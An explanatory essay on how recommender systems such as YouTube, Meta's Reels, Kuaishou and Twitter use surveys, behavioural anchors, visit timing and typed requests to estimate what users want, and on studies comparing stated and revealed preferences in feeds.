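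In January 2017 YouTube started using a survey to measure how satisfied users were with the videos they watched. Reuters reported later that year that the company was surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users. One version asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". YouTube used the answers to predict which videos other people would rate highly, and relied less on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which people pressed for many reasons.

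YouTube's executives admitted that ranking videos by satisfaction could help misinformation spread. If someone rated a video calling the moon landing a hoax as one of the best of their week, the system would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, told Reuters that the company would love the satisfaction measure to push such videos down, but that "people will report satisfaction on quite a variety of things".

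Goodrow gave a different answer on YouTube's blog in 2021. The survey now asked for one to five stars, and the company counted only time spent on videos that viewers gave four or five stars as "valued watchtime". If Ruth gave three stars to an hour of gossip and five to a 20-minute documentary, her valued watchtime would be 20 minutes. YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings people hadn't given, and kept some survey answers out of the training to check its predictions.

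But high ratings no longer guaranteed a recommendation. Goodrow wrote that someone might be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube didn't want to recommend it. Human evaluators judged whether videos were misleading or harmful, and YouTube used a model to extend their judgements to the whole site. After YouTube began to demote such videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. The company was trying to protect the public from misinformation, and perhaps its own reputation, rather than to find out whether people who liked flat-earth videos wished they didn't.

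YouTube still runs the surveys, and its current help page lists them among its main signals, along with watch and search history, subscriptions, likes and dislikes. YouTube tells video creators that the system has two goals, to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. Outsiders don't know how YouTube weights these signals, so they can't tell how often a survey answer changes what a viewer sees.

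The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) covers a Los Angeles trial in which Goodrow testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people value. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors documents that made engagement a priority and questioned him about an old company goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by 2016. In 2017, months after the satisfaction survey entered the formula, Reuters still described maximising viewing time as YouTube's chief goal, so the survey alone doesn't settle whether YouTube was designed to maximise time.

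Some of the questions are no longer about satisfaction. The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026) reports that in March YouTube began asking some viewers whether a video felt like "AI slop", meaning low-quality material made with AI. The answers ranged from "not at all" to "extremely". The question is about the video, so Ruth could answer "extremely" about a clip she had thoroughly enjoyed.

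### Meta's model for Facebook Reels

In January 2026 Meta described a survey model for Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Every day Meta picks some viewing sessions at random and asks a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and for who responds, then converts each to one of two values, roughly match or no match. This makes the model easier to train and removes some noise, but loses distinctions such as the one between a video that matched a viewer's interests a little and one that didn't match them at all.

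The model, called User True Interest Survey (UTIS), is small and takes as inputs the main Facebook ranking model's predictions of what a user will do with each video, plus some features of the user and the video. It estimates the probability that the user would be satisfied with the video. Meta adds this number to the final ranking formula, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and moves down those with low predicted interest. Meta also uses UTIS earlier, to decide which videos to consider for a user.

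Meta compared UTIS with the rule of thumb it had used before. *Precision* is the share of videos identified as matches that really were matches, according to the survey. *Recall* is the share of real matches that the method found, and *accuracy* is the share of all its judgements that were right. Together, Meta's percentages imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. For 1,000 videos, the results would look roughly like this:

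| | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Videos identified as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Of these, real matches | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

UTIS did improve on the old rule, but the old rule was a very weak baseline. Predicting that no video ever matched a viewer's interests would have been right about 61% of the time, more often than the old rule was. Even with UTIS, more than a third of the videos identified as matches were not. Social Media Today reported an improvement from 48.3% to more than 70%, but the first figure is the old rule's precision and the second is UTIS's accuracy.

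Meta then tested UTIS on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and Meta reports that retention improved. The increase in engagement is much larger than in other published tests of survey models, and the blog post includes no margin of error for it.

Asking how well something matches a person's interests is also fairly narrow. Ruth would have to answer that gossip matches hers extremely well.

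### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi and colleagues asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for "more posts like this", and called the answer *Retentive Relevance*. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and ran two other surveys for comparison. One asked whether the video was worth the person's time, and the other used the same interest question as UTIS.

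They first used four weeks of behaviour and other data, such as age group, to predict who would come back the next day. The predictions were right 78% of the time. Adding the survey answer about returning raised this to 83%, while the other two surveys made no significant difference. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%.

It is unsurprising that a question about coming back predicts return visits better than a question about whether a video was worth watching. The result still matters to a company, since people could easily have been wrong about their own plans. It is more surprising that the interest question failed to predict return visits, because Meta reports better retention from a model trained on it. The two findings can both be true, because one person's answer about one video may tell you little about whether they will return tomorrow, even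 if a feed full of better matches brings slightly more people back.

Bakhshi and colleagues also compared the answers for different kinds of content. For do-it-yourself and learning videos, people's stated likelihood of returning correlated more strongly with finding the video worth their time (0.69) than with interest (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it correlated more strongly with interest (0.65) than with finding the content worth their time (0.51). Ruth might truthfully say that she is very likely to come back for more gossip, while partly wishing she wouldn't.

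To use the answers in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as yes, the two unlikely answers as no, and left out the neutral ones. The model then adjusts the score that the main ranking system has already calculated:

- Above a probability of 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost.
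- Below 0.38, it gets a penalty that grows as the probability falls.
- Between the two, its score stays the same.

The middle range keeps low-confidence predictions from affecting the feed, but it also means the survey has no effect on many of the videos people see.

### Training the answers into the main model

Li and colleagues described Kuaishou's system in January 2026. They asked people "Are you satisfied with this video?", with "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain" as the possible answers. This question was about the video just watched, whereas Bakhshi and colleagues asked about an intention. Li and colleagues also trained the main ranking model on the answers instead of adjusting its scores afterwards.

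Kuaishou's main model learns continuously from an enormous amount of clicking and watching, which would swamp the few survey answers. Li and colleagues therefore used a technique called LoRA to add small sets of extra parameters to the model's lower layers. They also added a separate group of networks that learns which of two videos people find more satisfying. The main model can use what the extra parameters have learned, but the behavioural data can't overwrite them.

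A further step brings the main model's own ranking closer to the survey answers. Li and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots on people's choices between two replies. It uses pairs of videos in which one got a better survey answer than the other. Let *m* be the logarithm of the main model's score for the better video minus the logarithm of its score for the other, and let *q* be the same difference in the satisfaction network. The training penalty is:

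penalty = −log σ(0.1 × (m − q))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The penalty shrinks as *m* rises, so training pushes the main model to score the better video further ahead. The push is stronger when *m* is below *q*, that is, when the main model separates the two videos less clearly than the satisfaction network does. Unlike in the example of X and Y, nobody can look up the weight on satisfaction in the final formula, because only the main model's score decides what users see.

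Both teams tested their systems on live users. Li and colleagues ran their test for 7 days in two parts of the app, with 5.1% of the main traffic, and Bakhshi and colleagues ran theirs for 14 days.

| Change in the live test | Bakhshi and colleagues | Li and colleagues (two parts of the app) |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Sessions per user: +0.030% | "7-day lifetime": +0.042%, +0.043% |
| Likes | +0.169% | +0.497%, +0.243% |
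| Negative feedback | "Not interested": −2.6% | "Dissatisfied" answers: −0.652%, −1.129% |
| Watch time | Not reported | +0.563%, +0.456% |

The figures don't show which system is better, because the apps, users and measures were different. Both systems had tiny effects on retention. Bakhshi and colleagues' margin of error was 0.026, so the true increase in sessions could be almost nothing. They made claims about long-term intentions in their 2025 version, but in the version published in 2026 they say the results don't establish longer-run value to users.

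The clearest improvement was in negative feedback, which suggests that surveys work better for identifying videos people dislike than for bringing people back. But these tests provide little evidence about the case that matters most to Ruth, where more satisfaction would mean less watching. Companies have little reason to launch a system that reduces viewing, or to publish a paper about it.

The two teams also defended their questions in opposite ways. Li and colleagues found that people who said they were dissatisfied had engaged less with the video than they usually did, and took this as a sign that the answers were valid. Bakhshi and colleagues thought their survey added something new because its answers were only weakly related to engagement. Either can be a fair argument. A survey would be redundant if its answers matched behaviour perfectly, but we might suspect people of tapping at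 random if the two were unrelated.

*Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Kuaishou, suggests when surveys help most. Different kinds of behaviour can suggest different rankings, for example when a user is likely to watch one video for longer but more likely to share another. Shao and colleagues trained a model to assign higher uncertainty to videos on which these signals conflict. In 3 million samples, this uncertainty had a correlation of 0.65 with the gap between the rankings suggested by behaviour and by survey answers. A platform could therefore survey users more often about videos with conflicting signals. Ruth's gossip might not be among them, since she clicks on it, watches it to the end and comes back for more.

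## How else can a recommender be told what its users want?

A satisfaction survey only works if people answer it, and most don't. Platforms have other evidence, such as the buttons users press deliberately and the days they return, and some now let users type requests. Interpreting each source requires a separate assumption about what users mean by their actions.

### Using one button to interpret the rest

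Twitter users could once press "See less often" on a tweet that the app had notified them about. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used this button to interpret more ambiguous behaviour, such as clicking, replying and watching a video.

They treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 if not. "See less often" is the *anchor*, a behaviour whose relation to V they fix in advance, by assuming that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. They then estimate

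P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the tweet)

which a platform can use for ranking in place of a sum with hand-picked weights.

A simplified example shows how the anchor helps. Suppose Twitter sends 100,000 notifications, users value half of them, and they press "See less often" on 2,000, all of which are unwanted. Users therefore press the button on 4% of the 50,000 notifications they don't want. Suppose they also reply to 1,000 of the notifications and press the button on 3 of those. If 3 is 4% of the unwanted ones, about 75 are unwanted and 925 are wanted. A reply therefore implies a 92.5% chance that the user values the tweet, an estimate that doesn't require anyone to decide how many points a reply is worth.

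The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else a user has done, their chance of pressing the button depends on whether they value the tweet.
- Pressing it doesn't lead to any of the other behaviours. It is usually the last thing a user does with a tweet.
- A press means the same thing whether or not the user clicked on the notification first.

The simple sum goes wrong for clicks. People often open a notification to find out what it is before they reject it, so 1,200 of the 2,000 presses might come after a click. If users clicked on 20,000 notifications in all, the sum implies that 30,000 of those 20,000 were unwanted. Milli and colleagues got impossible answers of this kind when they assumed that, apart from their link to value, the behaviours were unrelated. They needed a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which behaviours depend on which, with arrows from clicking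 and opening to "See less often". They fitted three versions to three days of Twitter data, starting each time from a 50% chance that the user valued the tweet:

| What the user did | Behaviours unrelated | No arrows from clicking or opening to the button | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

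The zeros replace negative results. Without the arrows, watching a video counts as evidence that the user didn't want it. The full network also captured distinctions that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was a good sign if the user had come from a notification on the phone's home screen (0.91), but a weaker one if they were already in the app (0.64).

The network also needs the rates at which people click on tweets they value and on tweets they don't. Milli and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this a rough heuristic and warn that if Twitter built the algorithm to get clicks, people may click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value. The method would then treat those extra clicks as evidence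 of value.

A biased anchor can do more damage, especially if the bias is linked to one behaviour. If people sometimes press the button on tweets they value, and do so equally often whatever else they have done, the simple sum gives the wrong percentages but still ranks the behaviours correctly. But suppose people who write angry replies would rather argue than hide the tweet. Of the 1,000 tweets in the example, 500 might be unwanted, yet these people might press the button on only 3. The method would again conclude that users valued 92.5% of the 1,000.

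Something like this may have raised the 0.93 for replies, since Epstein and colleagues found that people's replies on X bore almost no relation to their stated values. Or replies to notifications may have been friendlier than replies in X's feed a few years later. Milli and colleagues judged their model by whether its estimates made sense, and didn't test whether ranking by those estimates left users better off. They warn that "favourite" would be a poor anchor, because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

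A button like this might suit Ruth. She could press it on a gossip clip she had enjoyed, because she wants to enjoy such things less, and that press would be closer to her meta-preference than anything else in her log. But the model has only one hidden variable, so the press would count as evidence that she hadn't valued the clip, just as a bored user's would. If she never pressed the button, her clicks and long viewing would count as signs of value.

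### Watching who comes back

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the length of a session may not reveal how much of it was driven by impulse. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look instead at the time between sessions. They assume that moreish content brings people back soon or not at all, while content that benefits them can still bring them back later.

They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, in which each event makes more events likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. At any moment,

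rate of visits = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the rate at which the user would open the app anyway. The sum runs over all past sessions, and *s* is the time since each one. Inside the brackets, the first term is the pull of impulse and the second is the pull of benefit. Each α is the average number of extra visits that a session directly triggers through that pull, and each β is how fast the pull fades. The model requires β₁ to be larger than β₂, so that impulse fades faster.

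Suppose Ruth spends one session on gossip and another on a documentary. With time in days, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, each session adds this much to her rate of visits per day:

| Time since the session | Gossip (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Documentary (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Both sessions trigger half an extra visit on average, so a count of her visits wouldn't distinguish them, but the timing does.

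The model describes each video by a list of numbers, and each user by two such lists, one for what tempts them and one for what benefits them. The better a session's videos match one of the user's lists, the larger the corresponding α. A program searches for the lists and fading speeds that make the user's actual visits most probable. The recommender then ranks videos using only the benefit list.

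Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data this search finds the right values, provided that people behave as the model assumes. Among other conditions, the two pulls must fade at different speeds, and what the app shows must not depend on when the user visited before. The second condition is hard to meet, because real recommenders keep adjusting the feed in response to what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also still applies. The visits can reveal a pull that fades quickly and one that fades slowly, but calling the slow one "benefit" is a normative assumption.

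The only tests so far used simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking by the estimated benefit list gave these users the most benefit possible in the set-up. Ranking by engagement, which mixed the two lists, gave them little more than half as much once temptation and benefit conflicted even slightly. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. At ten sessions a day, Ruth would need 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike, but the app's estimates for Ruth would then depend on the contented gossip watchers again, as they do with a survey-prediction model.

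I think the greater difficulty is that people keep coming back for many reasons besides benefit, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may have little to do with how the last session went. Ruth may have watched gossip every evening for years out of habit. The model might treat those visits as part of μ, or it might fit a slow-fading pull to them and so count gossip as doing her lasting good. Other people return because their friends are on the app. Useful content can also end visits, as when a repair video helps someone fix a tap.

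Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which benefit to users and long-term retention tend to go together, and they expect their method to do better on average than optimising for engagement. That may well be true, but an average is weak evidence about a user whose habits and judgement conflict. They also warn against using the model just to maximise daily users, because a company could do that by making every session harder to stop.

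### Letting people write what they want

Between December 2025 and October 2026, Meta gave users of Instagram, Threads and Facebook ways to type what they want to see. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the first, "Your Algorithm", for Reels. It shows an AI-generated summary of the topics Instagram thinks a user cares about, and the user can type topics they want to see more or less of. Ruth might be dismayed to see celebrity gossip at the top of her summary. Instagram extended the feature to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, and a change made in one place now applies to all three. Some recommended posts also carry a label, such as "From Running", that names the interest behind them.

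Threads, Meta's rival to X, introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026. A user writes a public post that starts with those words and asks for more or less of something, and their feed changes for three days (The Indian Express, *No more menu diving*). Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. In June, Threads added a private version that lasts one, three or seven days, according to a Ukrainian round-up by Сизов (2026), *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж*.

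Facebook's version followed in October. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that it builds on an earlier control for adding and removing topics. Users can now describe what they want in their own words, and Facebook may ask a follow-up question after they press "Interested" or "Not interested". Meta promises in *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) that recommendations will respond within the same session.

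The ranking system still makes most of the decisions. Meta says the system combines the typed text with everything it has already inferred about a person's tastes from their likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals. If Ruth asks for less gossip, the system has to identify which clips are gossip, weigh her request against her years of watching it, and choose what to show her instead. Users can't ask for fewer adverts, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*.

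The Threads controls suit passing interests, such as a live basketball game or a series someone hasn't finished and doesn't want spoiled. Ruth's wish is about the kind of person she is, but she would have to repeat it every week, while her viewing history grows without any effort. Facebook's older "Show less" button has a similar limit. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the button lowers the ranking score of similar posts only temporarily.

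A text box lets people express a meta-preference. Ruth could type "I wish I didn't enjoy gossip so much", which she couldn't say by picking from a list of topics. But the recommender can respond only by changing what it shows her, so it would probably treat this as a request for less gossip. That is a reasonable guess, but she might have wanted something else, such as kinder coverage of the same people.

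There is little evidence of how many people use these controls. Social Media Today's *Threads Expands Manual Algorithm Control Option* predicts that most people won't use them, or won't use them consistently enough to make much difference, and says their real value is the feeling of control. It gives no figures, but argues that few people used earlier feed and privacy controls either, even ones they had asked for.

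### Asking people to predict their own enjoyment

MovieLens, a film site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, has published figures on how often people answer a recommender's questions. Members rate films they have seen and get predictions for other films. From March 2023 to May 2024, the homepage asked members whether they had seen a particular film and, if not, how many stars they expected to give it.

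Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the answers in *You Know What You Will Like*. The site showed the question 3.0 million times, and members ignored it 98.8% of the time. But the 22,382 members saw it about 134 times each on average, and 3,200 (one in seven) made at least one guess, for a total of 26,020 guesses. For 551 of these guesses, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months.

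Chen and colleagues compared the guesses in these 551 cases with MovieLens's own predictions and with those of models they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The strongest model combined all the other predictions with facts about the film and the member.

| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
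| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

A coin flip would put 50% of the pairs in the right order. The difference between 72% and 66% could be chance, since only 77 members had rated two or more films differently, but the guess clearly beat both alternatives on the other measures. When Chen and colleagues added the guess to the combined model, its mean squared error fell by 26%. A member may know that the trailer didn't interest them, or that they love a director whose films they have never rated. This knowledge seems specific to the film, because members' earlier guesses about other films gave no detectable improvement, so a platform would have to keep asking members for new guesses.

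People might have stuck to their guesses when they rated the film. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month earlier, usually several years earlier. The guesses still correlated at 0.67 with those old ratings, which they couldn't have influenced. The machines did slightly better on these films, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73. Most of the films were old and popular, and the members had rated many others, so the machines had plenty of data.

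The sample is also far from random. Members later rated 10.2% of the films for which they had guessed five stars, but only 0.6% of those for which they had guessed one, presumably because people watch what they expect to like. The guess was still well ahead after weighting to correct for this, though weights can't correct for differences that the site didn't record. MovieLens members are film enthusiasts, who may know their own tastes unusually well.

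It is harder to see how this would work on Ruth's app. A few seconds' thought about a film can save someone two hours, but guessing how much she will like a 20-second clip takes about as long as watching it.

A person can also correctly predict that they will enjoy something without endorsing their taste for it. A star rating may be more considered than a click, since someone can give four stars to a difficult film that they admired more than enjoyed. But they are still rating the film, not their own taste. Ruth could correctly predict that she would give tonight's gossip five stars, and an app that used her prediction would show her more of it. The app could also ask whether she will be glad tomorrow that she watched it. If she said no, the app would at least have evidence of a conflict that her five stars don't show.

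## Do people get what they endorse when feeds follow what they say?

Researchers have measured fairly well how a feed changes when it follows what people say rather than what they click, but they know much less about whether people would approve of the new feed on reflection.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter, compared tweets chosen by the platform's engagement-based ranking with the most recent tweets from accounts users followed. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The extension covered the page while it worked so that users didn't see the tweets before judging them. Users then judged all the tweets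 in random order. More than half took part more than once, giving 1,730 sets of answers.

For each tweet, users rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If it was political, they also said which side it took and whether it attacked the other side. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they want to be shown tweets like it when they use Twitter.

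The tweets that engagement ranking chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. (A standard deviation here is the typical spread between users' chronological timelines.) Average anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is "not at all" and 1 is "slightly", and the share of tweets attacking the other side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%. Among political tweets, anger rose by 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm chose. In case readers had misjudged the authors' feelings, the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, and got similar results.

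Users' answers to the last question favoured engagement ranking by only 0.06 standard deviations for tweets in general, and for political tweets they favoured the chronological ones by 0.18. If engagement ranking gave people what they wanted, their answers should have clearly favoured it. Users were still happy enough to see most of the political tweets the algorithm chose. Counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, those tweets averaged 0.47, against 0.52 for the chronological ones.

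### A timeline built from the answers

The researchers then simulated a timeline based on each user's answers. They ranked the roughly twenty tweets the user had judged, with "yes" first, "indifferent" next and "no" last, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they broke ties against tweets that attacked the other side.

| Average | Chronological | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostile tweets |
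|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Tweets attacking the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Wish to see such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The stated-preference timeline was less angry and less hostile than the engagement timeline, and its tweets had made readers happier. It was still slightly angrier than the plain chronological list. The high scores in the last row are not evidence of success, because the researchers used the same answers to pick the tweets.

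Nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the reader's opponents made up 34% of political tweets under engagement ranking and 33% under stated-preference ranking. The stated-preference timeline also had a larger share of tweets from the reader's own side than either of the other timelines.

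The second version cut attacks on the reader's opponents to 17% of political tweets without giving users any less of what they had asked for. It subtracted half a point from each hostile tweet's score, so a hostile tweet that the user wanted (0.5) still ranked above one that left them indifferent (0). This was possible because a question with three answers leaves many tweets tied, and the researchers chose to break the ties in favor of civility. A company could break the same ties by expected watch time and still truthfully say that it ranked posts by what users wanted.

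The simulation's main limit is its small number of tweets. Two or three of each user's twenty typically appeared in both timelines, leaving about 18 distinct tweets, so the new timeline had to include more than half of them. About half of the 18 were there because engagement ranking had picked them. Twitter could choose from a far larger pool, and users might have said yes to polite posts from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants' politics may also matter, since 77% were Democrats or leaned that way. Nobody browsed the new timeline, so we don't know whether people would have been glad of it after a month.

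### Ten coins and an imaginary user

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and were told to react instinctively. Four posts came from sources the researchers classed as high-quality, such as fact-checkers and science magazines, and four from low-quality ones, such as conspiracy pages and fiercely partisan sites. Participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they would like in their ideal feed.

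They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but didn't react to them any more often. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had reacted to a kind of low-quality post to which they gave one coin or none, which Kim and colleagues counted as a gap.

That definition is broad. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a person who gives one coin to a partisan site is asking to see a fair amount of it. They don't contradict themselves by reacting to one such post. A one-minute timer and an instruction to act on instinct will also make some people act more impulsively than they do at home.

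Twenty of the 34 went on to an interview that counted towards the results. Each chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled that ranking less than random selections did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

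When asked to explain the gap, participants said that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms make money from attention, and that the most opinionated users react most and so have too much influence. One had liked a single conspiracy post and then been shown many more. These answers explain well why a platform might show people such posts, but they explain less well why the participants themselves had reacted to low-quality posts in a mock feed that no platform had personalised for them.

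The feeds participants designed were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, unlike the stated-preference timeline on Twitter. One participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other on purpose. The set of posts was deliberately balanced, which may account for some of this. The task was also different because Kim and colleagues used imaginary users, partly to reduce the pressure on participants to look good. This changed the question from "What do you want?" to "What should this person see?" Someone may want to read attacks on her opponents and also think that a good feed would have fewer of them. Her answer about the imaginary user might be closer to a meta-preference than her answer about herself, or it might only be a view about what is good for other people.

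Four of the twenty people produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted educational and trustworthy posts but didn't know which sources to trust. A person can endorse accuracy and still be unable to say which posts are accurate, so a platform that relied only on their ratings of individual posts would get their wishes wrong.

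### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

Facebook has tried ranking real users' feeds by stated judgements. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be judged "bad for the world". Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and moved those posts down the feed.

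The first version reduced objectionable content, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary said the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent on Facebook fell. Facebook approved this version. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

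Roose and colleagues don't report how large the fall in sessions was or how long the tests ran. People might have opened Facebook less because it had become duller, or because they had fewer arguments to go back to. The fall may also have been temporary, as the early rise was when Facebook dropped its clickbait penalties for some users.

The survey question was also about effects on the world, and people can want to see things they think are harmful. For example, someone may think a false rumour is harmful but still want to see it because her neighbours are reading it. The test is good evidence that a company will weaken a change its users' judgements support if the change reduces use, but it is much weaker evidence of what those users endorsed for themselves.

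### Asking people after the feed has changed

To find out whether people are better off, researchers have to give them different recommendations and ask them afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* did this with news articles. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 articles, then trained models to predict both answers from a person's responses to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each responded to 42 articles and then received a recommendation from the remaining ten. Some received the article they were predicted to actually most want to read, others the one they were predicted to ideally most want to read, and a third group a random article.

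The results below are for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations would have been different articles. Everyone read the recommended article in the end, including those who hadn't chosen it. The ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
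| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The experiment is unusually close to Ruth's situation. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a story about a paternity scandal, and the actual model did the reverse. People given what they would ideally read were also willing to pay 19% more for the service.

The 40% figure is less encouraging. The alternative to the recommended article was one picked at random from ten, so most people preferred a random pick to the article that best matched their ideals. Each person also received only one recommendation and rated it immediately, so the ratings don't show whether satisfaction lasts. Ruth might be pleased with one evening of finance tips but tired of them by the weekend.

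In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a longer change, though on only 15 people. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. A user creates preferences such as "see more science facts" or "avoid video games", and the extension asks short questions during videos to work out what each preference covers. It steers YouTube's algorithm by imitating the behaviour of someone with those preferences, and it also adds and removes videos directly. If a user watches several game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest a preference to avoid them.

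Over ten days, Barua and colleagues compared Compass with a version in which users had to remember to do all this themselves. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed and 58.7% of watch time with Compass, compared with 20.3% and 21.0% without it. Compass users revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, where people tended to forget about the system.

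These results suggest that text boxes and settings fail partly because people forget them, and that a reminder at the right moment can help. Ruth never dislikes a gossip clip, so she might not get the suggestion that follows a dislike. But Compass also shows users a summary of what they have been watching, which could prompt her to ask for less gossip. A system that proposes preferences can also influence them. If Ruth accepts "avoid celebrity news" because a box appeared while she was feeling guilty, her next feed will match her stated preference very well, even if she would not have formed that preference on her own.

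A larger experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) lasted two months and surveyed participants every week. One of its three feeds moved down posts by extremely frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, the researchers chose these aims rather than following what each user said they wanted. The result suggests that people may not miss toxic posts very much, even when nobody has asked them to give them up.

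### What the questions leave out

A user can give an honest answer to every question in a survey without ever being asked whether she approves of her own tastes. Suppose Ruth has just watched a gossip clip:

| Question | Ruth's honest answer | What the app would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Does this match your interests? | Extremely well | Show more gossip |
| Were you satisfied with it? | Yes | Show more gossip |
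| Do you want to be shown posts like this? | Tonight, yes | Show more gossip |
| How much would you ideally want to watch this? | Not much | Show less gossip |
| Are you glad that you enjoy this? | No | Unclear |

Meta's survey for Reels uses a version of the first question. People can be very satisfied with things others would want them to reject, as YouTube found with videos claiming the moon landing was faked. Ruth is satisfied with a clip that she would like to reject herself. The question with "ideally" in it comes much closer to asking about a meta-preference. But when Ruth answers it, she might mean that she would like to be a person who didn't want the clip, or only that she has to get up early.

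The Twitter results give some reason to doubt that people answer mainly to sound respectable. Participants readily said they wanted to see tweets attacking their opponents, which someone trying to seem fair-minded would be unlikely to admit. But they may have seen nothing wrong with such tweets, and so had no reason to hide their preference.

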